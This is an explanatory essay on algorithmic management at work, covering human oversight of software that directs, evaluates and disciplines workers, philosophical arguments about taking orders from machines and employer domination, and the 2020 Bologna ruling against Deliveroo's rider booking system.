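# Human control over AI that directs people at work: the arguments, the guidelines and the evidence

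## What it means for software to direct people at work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, monitor it, evaluate workers, and reward or discipline them. For example, an app offers trips to ride-hailing drivers, a handheld scanner directs warehouse workers, and a program draws up the rota for shop staff. Many ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) require that people stay in command of such systems. People disagree about what that involves in a workplace, and about whether taking direction from a machine wrongs anyone.

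In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines algorithmic management as the use of software, which "may include" AI, to fully or partly automate a human manager's traditional tasks. The definition includes even a program that assigns shifts by a fixed rule. An OECD policy brief on the same research points out that a law on AI therefore covers some of these tools but not others. The term "algorithmic management" comes from a 2015 paper on Uber and Lyft by Min Kyung Lee and three co-authors. Researchers have since applied it to warehouses, factories and shops, as the essay *Algorithmic Management* describes.

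Employers used clocks, machines and rules to direct work long before they used software. Factory owners in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain used bells and clocks to fix when work began and ended, and fined people who came late. In the decades around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor timed jobs with a stopwatch, broke them into parts and argued that managers should decide the best way to do each part. He called this scientific management. On the assembly line, the machinery then set the pace. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, call this technical control, because the line takes the place of a supervisor. They compare it with the bureaucratic control that spread after the Second World War, when employers directed staff through job descriptions, scripts and company rules. Computers entered workplaces in the 1950s and were common there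 by the 1980s. *Algorithms at Work* describes the newer systems as different in degree from these earlier forms of control. They record more of what workers do, give feedback at once where an appraisal took months, take in data from customers as well as managers, and are harder for workers to understand.

### Directing, evaluating and disciplining

Kellogg and colleagues classify this practice using a scheme that Richard Edwards devised in 1979, which divides an employer's control over work into direction, evaluation and discipline. Direction means specifying what a worker must do, in what order, within what time and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing the work to correct mistakes and identify workers who perform poorly. Discipline means punishing and rewarding workers so that they comply.

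Employers can use software to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. They direct workers by recommending actions, as when Uber prompted drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe, and by restricting choices, as when a food-delivery app shows couriers only some of the available shifts. They evaluate workers by recording their behaviour (haulage firms log braking, idling and lane departures) and by rating them. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score that combined the opinions of managers, peers and clients. Employers discipline workers by rewarding approved behaviour in real time and by replacing those who fall below a threshold. On some platforms, the system closes the accounts of drivers with low ratings.

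These divisions are less strict in practice. The OECD's brief lists 15 uses of these tools and puts both setting targets and sanctioning poor performance under evaluation, although Edwards's definitions would place the first under direction and the second under discipline.

The functions also depend on one another. Software that only specifies tasks does not direct anyone until somebody connects it to a record and a penalty. A navigation app specifies a route, but nothing happens to a motorist who ignores it. If an employer's app specifies the same route, logs the driver's refusal and offers fewer jobs the next day, it directs the driver in the full sense, because it tells a worker what to do, when or how, with consequences for not complying.

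### One shift in a warehouse

In a made-up example, a warehouse picker, who collects goods from the shelves to fill orders, starts a shift with a handheld scanner.

1. The software sends the picker to a shelf.
2. It sets a target of 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds.
3. The picker's rate falls to 80, one item every 45 seconds, and the software flags the fall to a supervisor.
4. The software cuts the picker's shifts for next week.
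5. It recommends that the company dismiss the picker.

Most of this has real counterparts. Kellogg and colleagues describe a large warehouse where the scanner program counted events such as lateness and searches of a bin that did not hold the right item, turned them into a score, and alerted a manager when the score stayed low. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), based on two years of ethnographic research with Amazon warehouse workers, reports that warehouses use the handheld device to measure pace against a set rate, and that managers use the resulting scores as grounds for sanction or termination. It also reports gaps between the labour Amazon's system tracked and the labour workers had actually put in, which people then had to sort out. The rate doesn't show whether the extra nine seconds an item that lower it from 100 to 80 came from a slow picker or a blocked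 aisle.

### From information to decision

Software at work can produce information, advice, recommendations, instructions and decisions. "80 items in the last hour" on a picker's screen is information, with no indication of what to do about it. A tip that heavy goods go faster with a trolley is advice, which the picker can ignore. A recommendation singles out one course of action for someone else to accept or reject, as in step five, where a manager must still choose whether to dismiss. An instruction requires the picker to act and attaches a consequence to refusal, as the shelf assignment does. A decision settles the matter, as in step four, where the software cuts the shifts and the rota changes whether or not anyone has told the picker.

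A software recommendation is an instruction if a worker can lose their job for ignoring it, so the label on the screen is a poor guide to which of the two the worker has been given. Kellogg and colleagues discuss a telecommunications company where software recommended which customers the salespeople should pursue, without showing why. The recommendations often went against the salespeople's judgement, so they only pretended to comply, and the employer ended up firing many of them.

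It is harder to say where a recommendation becomes a decision. Suppose the software recommends 200 dismissals in a year and a manager approves 198. On paper, a person decided every case. But the manager could equally have looked into each file and found the software nearly always right, or approved the 198 without checking. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the manager would have caught a bad recommendation, and the approval rate doesn't show that.

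The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers why a person approves a system's output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a habit known as automation bias, the process is in effect automated. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The paper's example is a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers still made the final decisions about custody, and they frequently followed the score. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a recommendation system to treat it as though it were operating alone, but it does not conclude that every recommendation system is a decision-maker.

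Another sign that software is directing people is that they have to justify overriding it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors treated overriding the software as part of the job, but a recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Both the doctors and the director had the formal power to disagree, but only the director had to account to colleagues for using it. Only five of the interviews concerned management, so they show that this happens but not how often.

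The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same problem in a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). EU data-protection law restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. A German agency, SCHUFA, calculated how likely people were to repay, and banks then chose whether to lend. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank draws strongly on it. If the court had counted only the bank's act as the decision, the applicant could have lost legal protection because the process was split between two companies. If the warehouse software is compared to SCHUFA and the manager to the bank, step five starts to look less like a recommendation.

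### When a person can step in

Four terms describe human involvement in such a process, and they differ mainly in when a person gets involved. Human-in-the-loop means a person must act or approve before an output takes effect. For example, if a dismissal requires a manager's signature, the manager can block it by doing nothing.

Human oversight is monitoring by people who can correct, override or stop a system, typically while it runs. With this kind of control, the cut in shifts goes through unless the overseer catches it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

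Human review comes after the decision, and usually the worker has to ask for it, so the picker in step four may already have lost a week's pay by the time a review begins. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, meaning work that an app or website organises by matching workers with customers, separates review from oversight. According to Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, the directive requires qualified staff to monitor and regularly evaluate the automated systems, and separately gives workers a right to an explanation of a decision and to a review on request.

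Human-in-command is the principle that people decide whether and how to use a system, remain responsible for it and have the final say over it. European bodies brought the phrase into AI ethics in the late 2010s. The principle applies before the system is installed and at every point afterwards. In the warehouse, it concerns whoever bought the software and chose to let picking rates affect the rota, though that person may never see an individual case.

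Writers use these terms differently. At a 2025 seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues record in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished three activities: approving outputs (in the loop), monitoring with the power to intervene (often called "on the loop"), and examining a result after someone contests it. She noted that the AI Act's notion of oversight covers only some of these. *Human Agency and Oversight* treats oversight as the general term and lists in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command as ways of achieving it. A company that promises its staff "human oversight" could therefore mean that a person signs off on every dismissal or that someone checks the settings once a year.

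The essay *Algorithmic Management* sets out the sociologist Alex Wood's scheme for grading whole systems by how much they leave to managers. Management by software is "conditional" when the system prompts managers to intervene, "high" when it runs without needing them, and "full" when they cannot intervene. Wood places most real cases in the conditional group and treats ride-hailing as a rare example of the high one. The five steps fall into different grades, because step three depends on a supervisor while step one runs by itself.

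### Who decides, who can overrule, who answers

Three questions bring out these differences at each step: who decides, who can overrule the decision, and who answers for it, meaning who must explain it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Lee and colleagues compared their workplaces using very similar questions. For a warehouse with an ordinary division of labour, the answers might be as follows.

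| Step | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sends the picker to a shelf | The software | In principle a supervisor; in practice hardly anyone, since the next task arrives within seconds | The employer for the route, the picker for following it |
| 2. Sets 100 items an hour | Whoever chose the number, or the formula behind it | A manager with access to the settings | The employer, though the picker has to explain any shortfall |
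| 3. Flags a fall to 80 | The software picks out the case; the supervisor chooses a response | The supervisor, who can ignore the flag but perhaps not delete it | The supervisor |
| 4. Cuts next week's shifts | The software | A scheduler, if the system allows changes and someone notices | The employer in name; on the warehouse floor, possibly nobody |
| 5. Recommends dismissal | The manager on paper; in effect the software, if approval is routine | The manager beforehand, a reviewer afterwards | The manager who signs, and the employer |

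"The software" is shorthand in that table. Each automatic step follows a rule that people wrote, bought and switched on, so people chose in advance how such steps should go. Workers seem well aware of this. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 Indian gig workers who dealt with the app as their manager but still believed that teams of people controlled the rules on pay and orders. The target of 100 shows why the earlier choice matters, because a supervisor who excuses one slow hour overrules a flag but does not change the target.

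Workers also need to know enough to use their power to overrule the software. Kellogg and colleagues describe Amazon's "chaotic storage" system, which assigned goods to shelves by available space, without grouping similar items. Workers could not work out where anything was without the system, so they had no way of finding items when it broke down and no basis for choosing a different shelf if they doubted its directions.

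People can have to answer for decisions they had no part in making. Bankers told Lee and colleagues that an automated system approved or refused loans, and that customers then asked them for reasons they did not have. In the OECD's survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 28 per cent of those whose firms use such tools worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, making this their most common concern. The warehouse supervisor is in the same position as the bankers when the picker asks about next week's rota. The supervisor can see that the shifts have gone, but may be unable to explain the cut or reverse it.

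## The view that no one should take orders from a machine

Some critics would object to software directing warehouse workers even if it made no mistakes, because a machine would be giving the orders. They would object even if it sent each picker along the shortest route, set a pace that most people could keep up without strain, and cut shifts only when someone had slowed down for no good reason.

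Royer (2021), in *The Artificiality of AI*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, calls it "morally deplorable" to let machines manage employees without human involvement. But most of the column is about harm. Shop and restaurant workers complained of exhaustion and depression because automated systems kept changing their rotas, Uber Eats couriers complained of falling pay, and Amazon expected warehouse staff to pack 700 items an hour. An employer could fix all of these problems and keep the software. A critic who thinks direction by machine is wrong in itself therefore needs an argument that would hold even without these harms. Such arguments appeal to dignity, answerability or foresight.

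### The worker as the subject of work

The best-known image behind the argument from dignity comes from the factories of Victorian Britain. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that a craftsman makes use of a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of" the worker. He meant that the craftsman moves the tool, whereas the factory worker has to follow the machine's movements. The worker's skill also passes to the machine, so the owner can replace workers without stopping production.

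Marx did not conclude that machines should never direct people. He took two descriptions of the factory from Andrew Ure, who admired it. In one, workers skilfully tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton and the workers are among its organs. Marx thought the first could describe any large-scale use of machinery, but the second described only its use by capital. He also mocked economists who mistook an attack on the capitalist use of machines for an attack on machines themselves. He compared them to a murderer who blames the knife, then asks the jury whether they want to abolish knives.

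Catholic teaching on work supplies a moral premise that Marx's image lacks. Pope John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* (1981), an encyclical (a formal letter on Church doctrine), describes a person as a being who can act in a planned and rational way and decide about himself. Because workers are persons, they are the "subject" of work, which means that they are its true authors and that it exists for their sake. Machines and computers are products of earlier human work and remain instruments however advanced they become. In the encyclical's view, employers who treat a worker as one more instrument of production reverse the proper order.

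1. A worker is a person who can reason and decide, and work should let that person use those abilities.
2. Machines are things, and things should serve persons.
3. When software decides what to do and the worker only carries it out, the person serves the thing.
4. So direction by software wrongs the worker, even when its instructions are sensible.

John Paul did not quite assert the third step. He warned only that in some instances technology can turn from an ally into "almost" an enemy, for example when mechanisation takes away a worker's satisfaction, creativity and responsibility. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on AI, comes closer. It says that AI frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines, and that current approaches can deskill them and wear down their sense of agency. It concludes that AI should assist human judgement, not replace it. Its firmest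 rule is that people should never delegate decisions about a patient's treatment to AI, but its paragraphs on work contain no such rule about rotas or dismissals.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to AI. He called for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than profit, as the Associated Press reported in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). A person could support both demands and still think that software should be allowed to give people orders.

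### Who can give an order

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall built a theory of morality on the difference between giving someone information and giving them an order. A warehouse picker who goes to aisle nine after a supervisor mentions that it is blocked has made a mistake, while one who refuses the supervisor's order to go to aisle ten has defied the supervisor. An order creates what he calls, in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, a second-personal reason, which depends on one party's authority to make a demand of another and makes the other answerable for how they respond.

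A review of Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the idea with his example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. The private has a reason to do them even if they achieve nothing, and would wrong the sergeant by refusing. Everyday conversation works in a similar way. In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM, Darwall pointed out that the interviewer's question had itself given him some reason to reply, because he recognised the interviewer's standing to ask it.

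An order creates such a reason only if the speaker has the authority to bind the listener, as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard notes in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, a commentary on Darwall. A stranger who walks into the warehouse and orders the picker to aisle ten gives the picker no reason to go. In Darwall's definition, as *Theoretical Anarchism* reports it, the relations of authority and accountability hold "between persons". The Vatican says that, between a machine and a human being, only the human is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences. Together these ideas give a second argument against taking orders from a machine.

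1. An order gives someone a reason to obey only if whoever issues it has authority over them.
2. Such authority exists only between beings who can answer to one another.
3. Software cannot answer to anyone, because it can neither justify a demand nor take the blame for a bad one.
4. So software cannot give a genuine order.
5. An employer who punishes workers for disobeying software therefore punishes them for refusing something they did not owe.

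The argument needs the fifth step because the fourth shows only that a scanner's instructions have no moral force of their own, and that alone wrongs nobody. The fifth is also the step an employer will dispute, replying that the picker owes obedience to the company and the scanner merely passes on the company's wishes.

Darwall's theory is about people, and others have had to extend it to AI. One attempt, the forum post *A.I. and the Second-Person Standpoint*, stresses his point that resentment and blame make sense only towards someone who can understand a moral demand and respond to it. A warehouse picker may swear at the scanner, but only as someone might swear at a jammed drawer. If the picker resents the instruction, the resentment has to be directed at a person, and in a heavily automated warehouse there may be no obvious person to blame.

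### Foreseeing what a choice will bring

Robert Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, argues from a feminist theory of freedom rather than from what machines are. On this theory, people express who they are by making choices, which they can do only if their choices have predictable results. Donoghue imagines a woman who wants to eat healthily and orders the healthiest dish on the menu, but the restaurant keeps bringing her something else, apparently at random, so her choices never get her any closer to what she wants.

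1. People are free to the extent that they can pursue their own aims through their choices.
2. They can do so only if they can reasonably foresee what their choices will bring.
3. Software makes the consequences of a worker's choices harder to foresee than a human manager does.
4. So workers under software are less free.

Donoghue says that more foresight is better but not how much is enough, and he presents this as one account of freedom among several. So his conclusion is a matter of degree, and it depends on a comparison with human managers. This comparison is the third premise, which he defends on technical and social grounds.

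The technical part concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. Anyone who knows the rules of a simple tax program can work out in advance what it will calculate. A large machine-learning model may have billions of adjustable numbers, and even its developers often cannot trace how it reached a result. Donoghue adds, following the writer Kartik Hosanagar, that the better a program copes with new situations, the harder it is to predict. In 2016, Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo baffled experts with a move that later proved brilliant. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without studying human games, beat the original 100–0 and played moves that commentators called "alien".

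Go is an imperfect comparison, though. People couldn't predict AlphaGo's moves, but they knew the rules and what counted as winning. In the same way, a ride-hailing company could use machine learning to match drivers with passengers and still publish a fixed list of what will get a driver's account closed. Much workplace software doesn't use machine learning. A warehouse program that removes one shift from any picker who averages below 90 items an hour may be harsh, but pickers can foresee exactly what it will do.

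Donoghue's evidence comes mainly from platform work, where companies have made few such commitments. Couriers he interviewed in Britain talked of deactivation, the closing of a worker's account, "for no apparent reason". He also cites a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California by the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United. Two in three had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, and 81 per cent said the apps were their main source of income. As a result of deactivation, 18 per cent lost their car and 12 per cent their home. Rideshare Drivers United campaigns on this issue, so the drivers it reached may not be typical. The figures show how much it matters to drivers to be able to foresee a deactivation, but not how many deactivations came as a surprise. Other research that Donoghue cites found that drivers accept passengers who seem dangerous because they fear deactivation.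 Uber states in its policy that it will not penalise drivers for refusing, but they cannot predict what will happen if they do.

Pay raises the same difficulty. Uber adjusts fares to supply and demand, and a British drivers' union wants it to pay a flat £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute instead. A ten-mile trip lasting half an hour would then bring in £40, which a driver could work out before accepting the trip. An app could apply the flat rate just as easily as the variable one. The union is asking for a stable rule, which would let drivers predict their pay better without giving them a human manager.

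Donoghue argues that explanations do not solve the problem because they usually come too late. An app might tell a driver that three more trips during Friday's peak would have earned a £75 bonus, but the company may have changed the system by the following Friday. He also imagines an app that advises the driver to accept 90 per cent of trips between four and seven to qualify next week. That would help if the company kept to it, but that is the company's choice and has little to do with how complex the model is.

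The social part of the argument is about what workers know of other people. A worker whose parent has just died can expect colleagues and managers to lighten the load, even without a written rule. Workers can imagine how a request will look to a manager, and can tell from a change of tone that a warning is coming. Donoghue argues that software offers none of this. He interviewed a courier for Amazon Flex, which pays drivers to deliver parcels from their own cars. On a first shift, in central London, the courier took about a dozen parcels back to the depot to avoid ringing doorbells too late. The next day Amazon sent an apparently automated email saying it expected drivers to try to deliver every parcel. The courier asked for some slack on a first day and received much the same answer.

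The story doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the second reply. An employee working from a script could have sent it. The courier had run into a rule that allowed no exceptions, and human organisations have many such rules.

Donoghue's last social point is that workers can challenge human managers through unions, grievance procedures and employment tribunals, where a manager has to explain a decision aloud. Couriers with ordinary employment contracts told him that their union dealt with disputes every week. Its agreement with the employer barred the use of tracking data to single people out for discipline. These couriers were better protected than the self-employed ones, but they had human managers as well as employment rights and a union. The self-employed couriers had neither, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of human managers from that of the rights and the union.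 The clause on tracking data suggests that the rights matter a great deal, because the workers won it by bargaining with their employer and did not need to bargain with the software.

### Traffic lights and conveyor belts

Traffic lights direct drivers, who risk a fine if they disobey, and conveyor belts set the pace for everyone who works along them. Few people think it insulting to have to stop at a red light, so direction by a machine cannot be wrong in every case.

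This objection weakens the argument from dignity most. A defender can answer that the light briefly interrupts a journey the driver has chosen, while the scanner directs the worker for a whole shift. That is true, but the wrong then lies in how little the worker gets to decide, and a human supervisor with a stopwatch can leave just as little. John Paul's own image of the worker as "a cog in a huge machine" described people under an over-centralised bureaucracy, whose orders came from other people. The 1981 encyclical also denies that equipment can be an impersonal "subject" on which workers depend. In his account, equipment shapes their work, but any dependence is on God and on the people whose work and initiative lie behind the equipment. If so, it is the factory owner who uses the workers, by means of the belt, and the third step of the argument fails. A serious complaint remains against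 employers who design jobs that need no judgement, and it applies whether a person or a program hands out the tasks.

Traffic lights are less of a problem for the argument from answerability. A traffic light only signals a rule that a public authority made. Drivers who break the rule answer to the police and the courts, and they can contest the fine in front of a person. The scanner that sends a warehouse picker to a shelf arguably conveys the employer's demand in the same way.

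The cut in shifts is a harder case. Suppose the company told the software to maximise orders per hour, and the software calculated that giving this picker fewer shifts would help. Nobody at the company considered the picker or decided on the cut. If the general instruction is enough to make the cut the company's order, the argument rules out almost nothing, since some person switched on every system. If somebody must have adopted the particular demand and be able to defend it, the argument rules out a good deal of automated management. The stricter reading seems closer to what Darwall has in mind, because being answerable to someone means little if they cannot say what they asked of you or why. But it also applies to some demands that people pass on. The bankers who told Lee and colleagues that they had to deliver loan refusals they couldn't explain were in the scanner's position, and a supervisor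 who enforces a head-office rule without knowing the reason for it is not much better placed.

The argument from foresight does not apply to traffic lights, so they are not a counterexample to it. A red light is about as predictable as direction can be, and so is a belt that runs at a steady speed.

### Moody managers

Human managers can be arbitrary too. They have favourites, lose their tempers and change their minds, and anyone who has worked for a bad one may find the case for human direction rather optimistic. This objection applies mainly to the argument from foresight, which is that people are easier to predict than machines.

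Donoghue replies that workers can learn to predict even an unfair manager. They get to know the manager's temper, warn one another, and put off asking for a rise until a better day. He does not excuse the unfairness, but he thinks such a manager leaves workers more room to plan than an app does. This is plausible for a manager they see every day, but less so for one who started last week or works in another city.

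Workers also get to know software. Royer describes research on Uber drivers who logged off together to push up the price, and who cancelled shared rides once the first passenger was on board, to avoid long detours. To exploit the system like this, drivers must be able to predict some of its behaviour. Donoghue could answer that, as he notes, companies change their systems to stop such tricks and have reasons to keep the rules obscure. But these are the company's decisions, so they give some support to the rival view that the real wrong is domination, here the employer's power to change the rules at will.

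So the foresight argument applies only when comparing particular arrangements. It is a reason to prefer a familiar manager to an app whose rules keep changing, but also to prefer a program with fixed, published rules to an unpredictable manager. The other two arguments do not depend on whether the manager or the machine is easier to predict, because even an unpredictable manager is a person whom the worker can ask for reasons and blame for bad ones.

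### Machines that give reasons

Language models can hold a conversation, and much of the case against direction by software assumes that software cannot. A model acting as shift manager could tell the picker why their hours had been cut, hear about the blocked aisle, check the records and restore the shifts, which is more than some human supervisors do.

So it is no longer true in general that software cannot justify a demand. If one program cuts the picker's shifts and a language model explains the cut afterwards, the explanation may be only a well-phrased guess, but a single model could make the decision and explain it. The answerability argument must then rely on the other half of its third premise, that software cannot take the blame. A manager who treats someone unfairly can be ashamed of it, make amends, or lose the job. A company can correct or replace a model, and the model can produce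 an apology, but it is hard to see who has then been held to account. The Vatican says that AI can simulate an empathetic response but that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. Some philosophers think future machines might have enough freedom to bear responsibility. If they are right, the argument would permit orders from those machines, since it objects to superiors who cannot answer for what they demand, whatever they are made of. The argument is also unlikely to persuade followers of Joseph Raz, who judge an authority by whether obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

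The argument from dignity is equally strong whether or not the system converses with workers, because a system that converses can leave them with just as few decisions to make.

The effect on foresight is mixed. Some models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so Donoghue's claim that algorithms have no exposure to social context is too strong for them. Such a model can take into account that people usually get some leeway on their first day, and that ten at night is late to ring a stranger's doorbell. The Amazon courier could have explained the situation to it before turning back, whereas Donoghue says software rules out sounding out a manager in this way. But a manager that weighs circumstances is harder to predict than one that applies a fixed rule, as Hosanagar's trade-off would suggest. The model's answer is also useful only if the company will stand by it. If the model says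 that it is fine to take the parcels back, and a separate scoring system marks the courier down the next morning, the conversation has made matters worse.

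## The view that the wrong lies in the employer's unchecked power

A worker who gets a sensible answer from an AI manager still depends on the company to honor it. Some political philosophers think this dependence is the real wrong in management by software. In their view, owners and managers rule workers through programs much as they used to rule them through foremen. If so, putting a person back between the program and the worker solves little, because owners and managers keep the same power.

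### Freedom as non-domination

The argument comes from republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom that is much older than the American party of that name. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave it its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with a person's choices at will. One of his examples is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave would count as free on a common view, which defines freedom as the absence of interference. Pettit considers the slave dominated, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. On Pettit's definition, people can also face interference and still be free, provided they control it. For example, a speed limit restricts drivers, but they can vote out the politicians who set it.

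*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) uses a later version of Pettit's definition, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices in ways the other cannot control. Interference includes penalising an option as well as removing it. If someone can choose between X, Y and Z, a penalty for Z leaves them with X, Y and what Pettit calls Z-minus. Suppose a ride-hailing app starts offering fewer trips to drivers who refuse one. Drivers can still refuse, but refusing is now a worse option, and they had no say in the change.

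In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies this way of thinking to ordinary jobs. She uses "government" to mean any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so firms have governments, just as states do. A government is private if the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to hold it to account. She argues that most American workplaces fit this description, since employers there can usually dismiss staff for almost any reason. One of her examples is Apple, whose shop staff spent up to half an hour a day, unpaid, waiting for their belongings to be searched. Anderson answers the objection that unhappy workers can leave by pointing out that Italians could emigrate under Mussolini, who was still a dictator.

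Pettit himself is more hopeful about employment. As Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge, he and the political theorist Robert Taylor think workers can have considerable control over their work if labour markets are open and competitive, or if everyone has a basic income. The two sides mostly agree on what freedom is but disagree about the economy. A warehouse picker with three other employers nearby has some bargaining power because she can threaten to leave, but she has much less if all three have bought the same software and set the same picking rate.

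### Who dominates whom, and by what means

Nineteenth-century labour reformers held that employers dominate workers in three ways: people without property have to work for somebody, their weak position lets the employer write the contract, and the boss decides what they do once they are at work. Muldoon and Raekstad concentrate on the working day, when managers control what workers know, which tasks they do, how they do them, and how their performance is rewarded or punished. Managers had all these powers before software. A company that introduces algorithmic management delegates some of them to a program as well as to individual managers.

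Muldoon and Raekstad call the result algorithmic domination. It exists when a person is subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines how some or all of that power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm's instructions can reach the worker without anyone interpreting them or making a decision. A scanner that sends a picker to a shelf and a program that cuts the picker's shifts by itself both meet this condition. A recommendation to dismiss does not, because a manager still has to act on it. So a company could end the algorithmic domination of its pickers by making a supervisor approve every instruction, but the pickers would still be subject to the company's power and have no control over it.

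On this account, the owners and managers, acting together as a company, dominate the workers. Muldoon and Raekstad draw on studies of ride-hailing and food delivery to show how. Companies withhold information. In one study, Uber drivers could see a passenger's average rating before accepting a trip but not the destination, so they could not tell whether the trip would leave them stranded. Companies also steer workers' choice of tasks by changing pay from minute to minute, sometimes to suit what they know of a particular worker's habits. And they use customers' ratings to decide who gets rewards and who loses an account. One driver told researchers that this left workers "at the mercy of random people", but the company decides what happens to a worker with a low rating.

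Pay is the least clear of these cases. A bonus for working on Friday night seems to improve one of a courier's options without worsening the others, unless the company lowers its ordinary rates at the same time. If couriers then need the bonus to earn what they earned before, staying at home on Friday has become Z-minus.

Muldoon and Raekstad distinguish how far a company dominates its workers from how harshly it uses its power. A company that hides information dominates its workers more, because they find it harder to contest its decisions. When it removes managers who might have compromised over an order, it uses the same power more harshly. A humane supervisor can therefore make a picker's life easier, just as a kind master can make a slave's life easier, but the picker is still dominated. For the same reason, Muldoon and Raekstad do not accept higher pay or a company's promise to "do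 better" as a cure.

Muldoon and Raekstad argue that people hold the power even when an algorithm issues the commands, because people designed the system for a purpose, and owners and managers chose to install it and keep it running. They say this would still be the morally relevant choice if the software one day needed no human help. In their view, companies have enlarged an old power rather than created a new kind. This argument is less dramatic and easier to defend than the claim that machines now rule workers.

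It is also unclear how much of the domination comes from software. In *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, Hickson (2023) argues that gig workers are less free than typical employees because their legal and economic position is precarious and fewer institutions protect them. He proposes rebuilding workers' rights. If he is right, a courier who gained an employment contract but kept using the same app would be much freer.

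### Deliveroo's riders in Bologna

In 2019, three unions from the Italian confederation CGIL sued the food-delivery company Deliveroo over how its riders booked their hours. On 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna, a court in northern Italy, ruled on Deliveroo's claim that its system did not record or consider why riders missed work.

Each Monday, Deliveroo opened the following week's sessions for booking in three stages. The 15 per cent of riders with the best scores could book from 11 am, the next 25 per cent from 3 pm, and the rest from 5 pm. Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups, testified that the first group could book as many as 40 hours a week, the second 13 to 17, and the third one or two.

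The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation measured how often a rider worked from 8 to 10 pm between Friday and Sunday, when most customers ordered. Prisco's reliability had dropped from 86 to 81 per cent after some late cancellations. The drop put him in the last group, and by his own figures he lost more than ten hours' work a week as a result.

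The unions argued that the system punished strikers. A rider who joined a strike missed a booked session, lost points and got less work afterwards. A union official testified that this had made riders reluctant to strike. The judge, Chiara Zompì, rejected all three of Deliveroo's answers.

- Deliveroo said that booking was optional, because riders could also log in whenever a session was free. Zompì found that bookings could take up most sessions, and Prisco had never found a free one.
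- It said that riders could cancel at any time before a session without harming their score. Its own website warned that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice might lower it. Strikers who cancelled earlier than that would have given the company time to replace them.
- It said that a rider who was ill or on strike could log in and refuse every order. But the app accepted a login only from inside the delivery zone, so the rider would have had to turn up for work in order not to work.

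Deliveroo never explained to the court exactly how it calculated the scores. It accepted that it did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider had missed a session, and argued that this was appropriate because riders were self-employed. The system treated riders who stayed away for a trivial reason the same as those who were on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. The unions called it blind. Zompì ruled that it was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that a rule which looked neutral put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian courts treat union activity as a form of personal belief, which discrimination law protects.

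The most damaging evidence came from Deliveroo's only witness, Martino Madelli, who said that the company considered a rider's reasons for missing a session in two cases. If an accident stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the site crashed, a program could simulate the missed session and restore the rider's score. Internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. Zompì concluded that the company could consider riders' reasons whenever it wanted, and had deliberately chosen not to do so for strikes and illness.

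She awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and to publish an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Deliveroo had dropped the staggered booking times on 2 November, shortly before the final hearing, and argued there was nothing left to decide.

Zompì condemned Deliveroo's booking system, but many accounts of the case blame an algorithm called Frank. Wray's *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over 'Discriminatory' Deliveroo Algorithm* quotes a CGIL leader who said the judge had established that "'Frank' is blind", and the subtitle of Purificato's *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (2021) also refers to Frank's blindness. Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders to riders and had nothing to do with the scores. Blaming Frank also obscures Zompì's main point, that people at the company had decided what the booking system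 would ignore.

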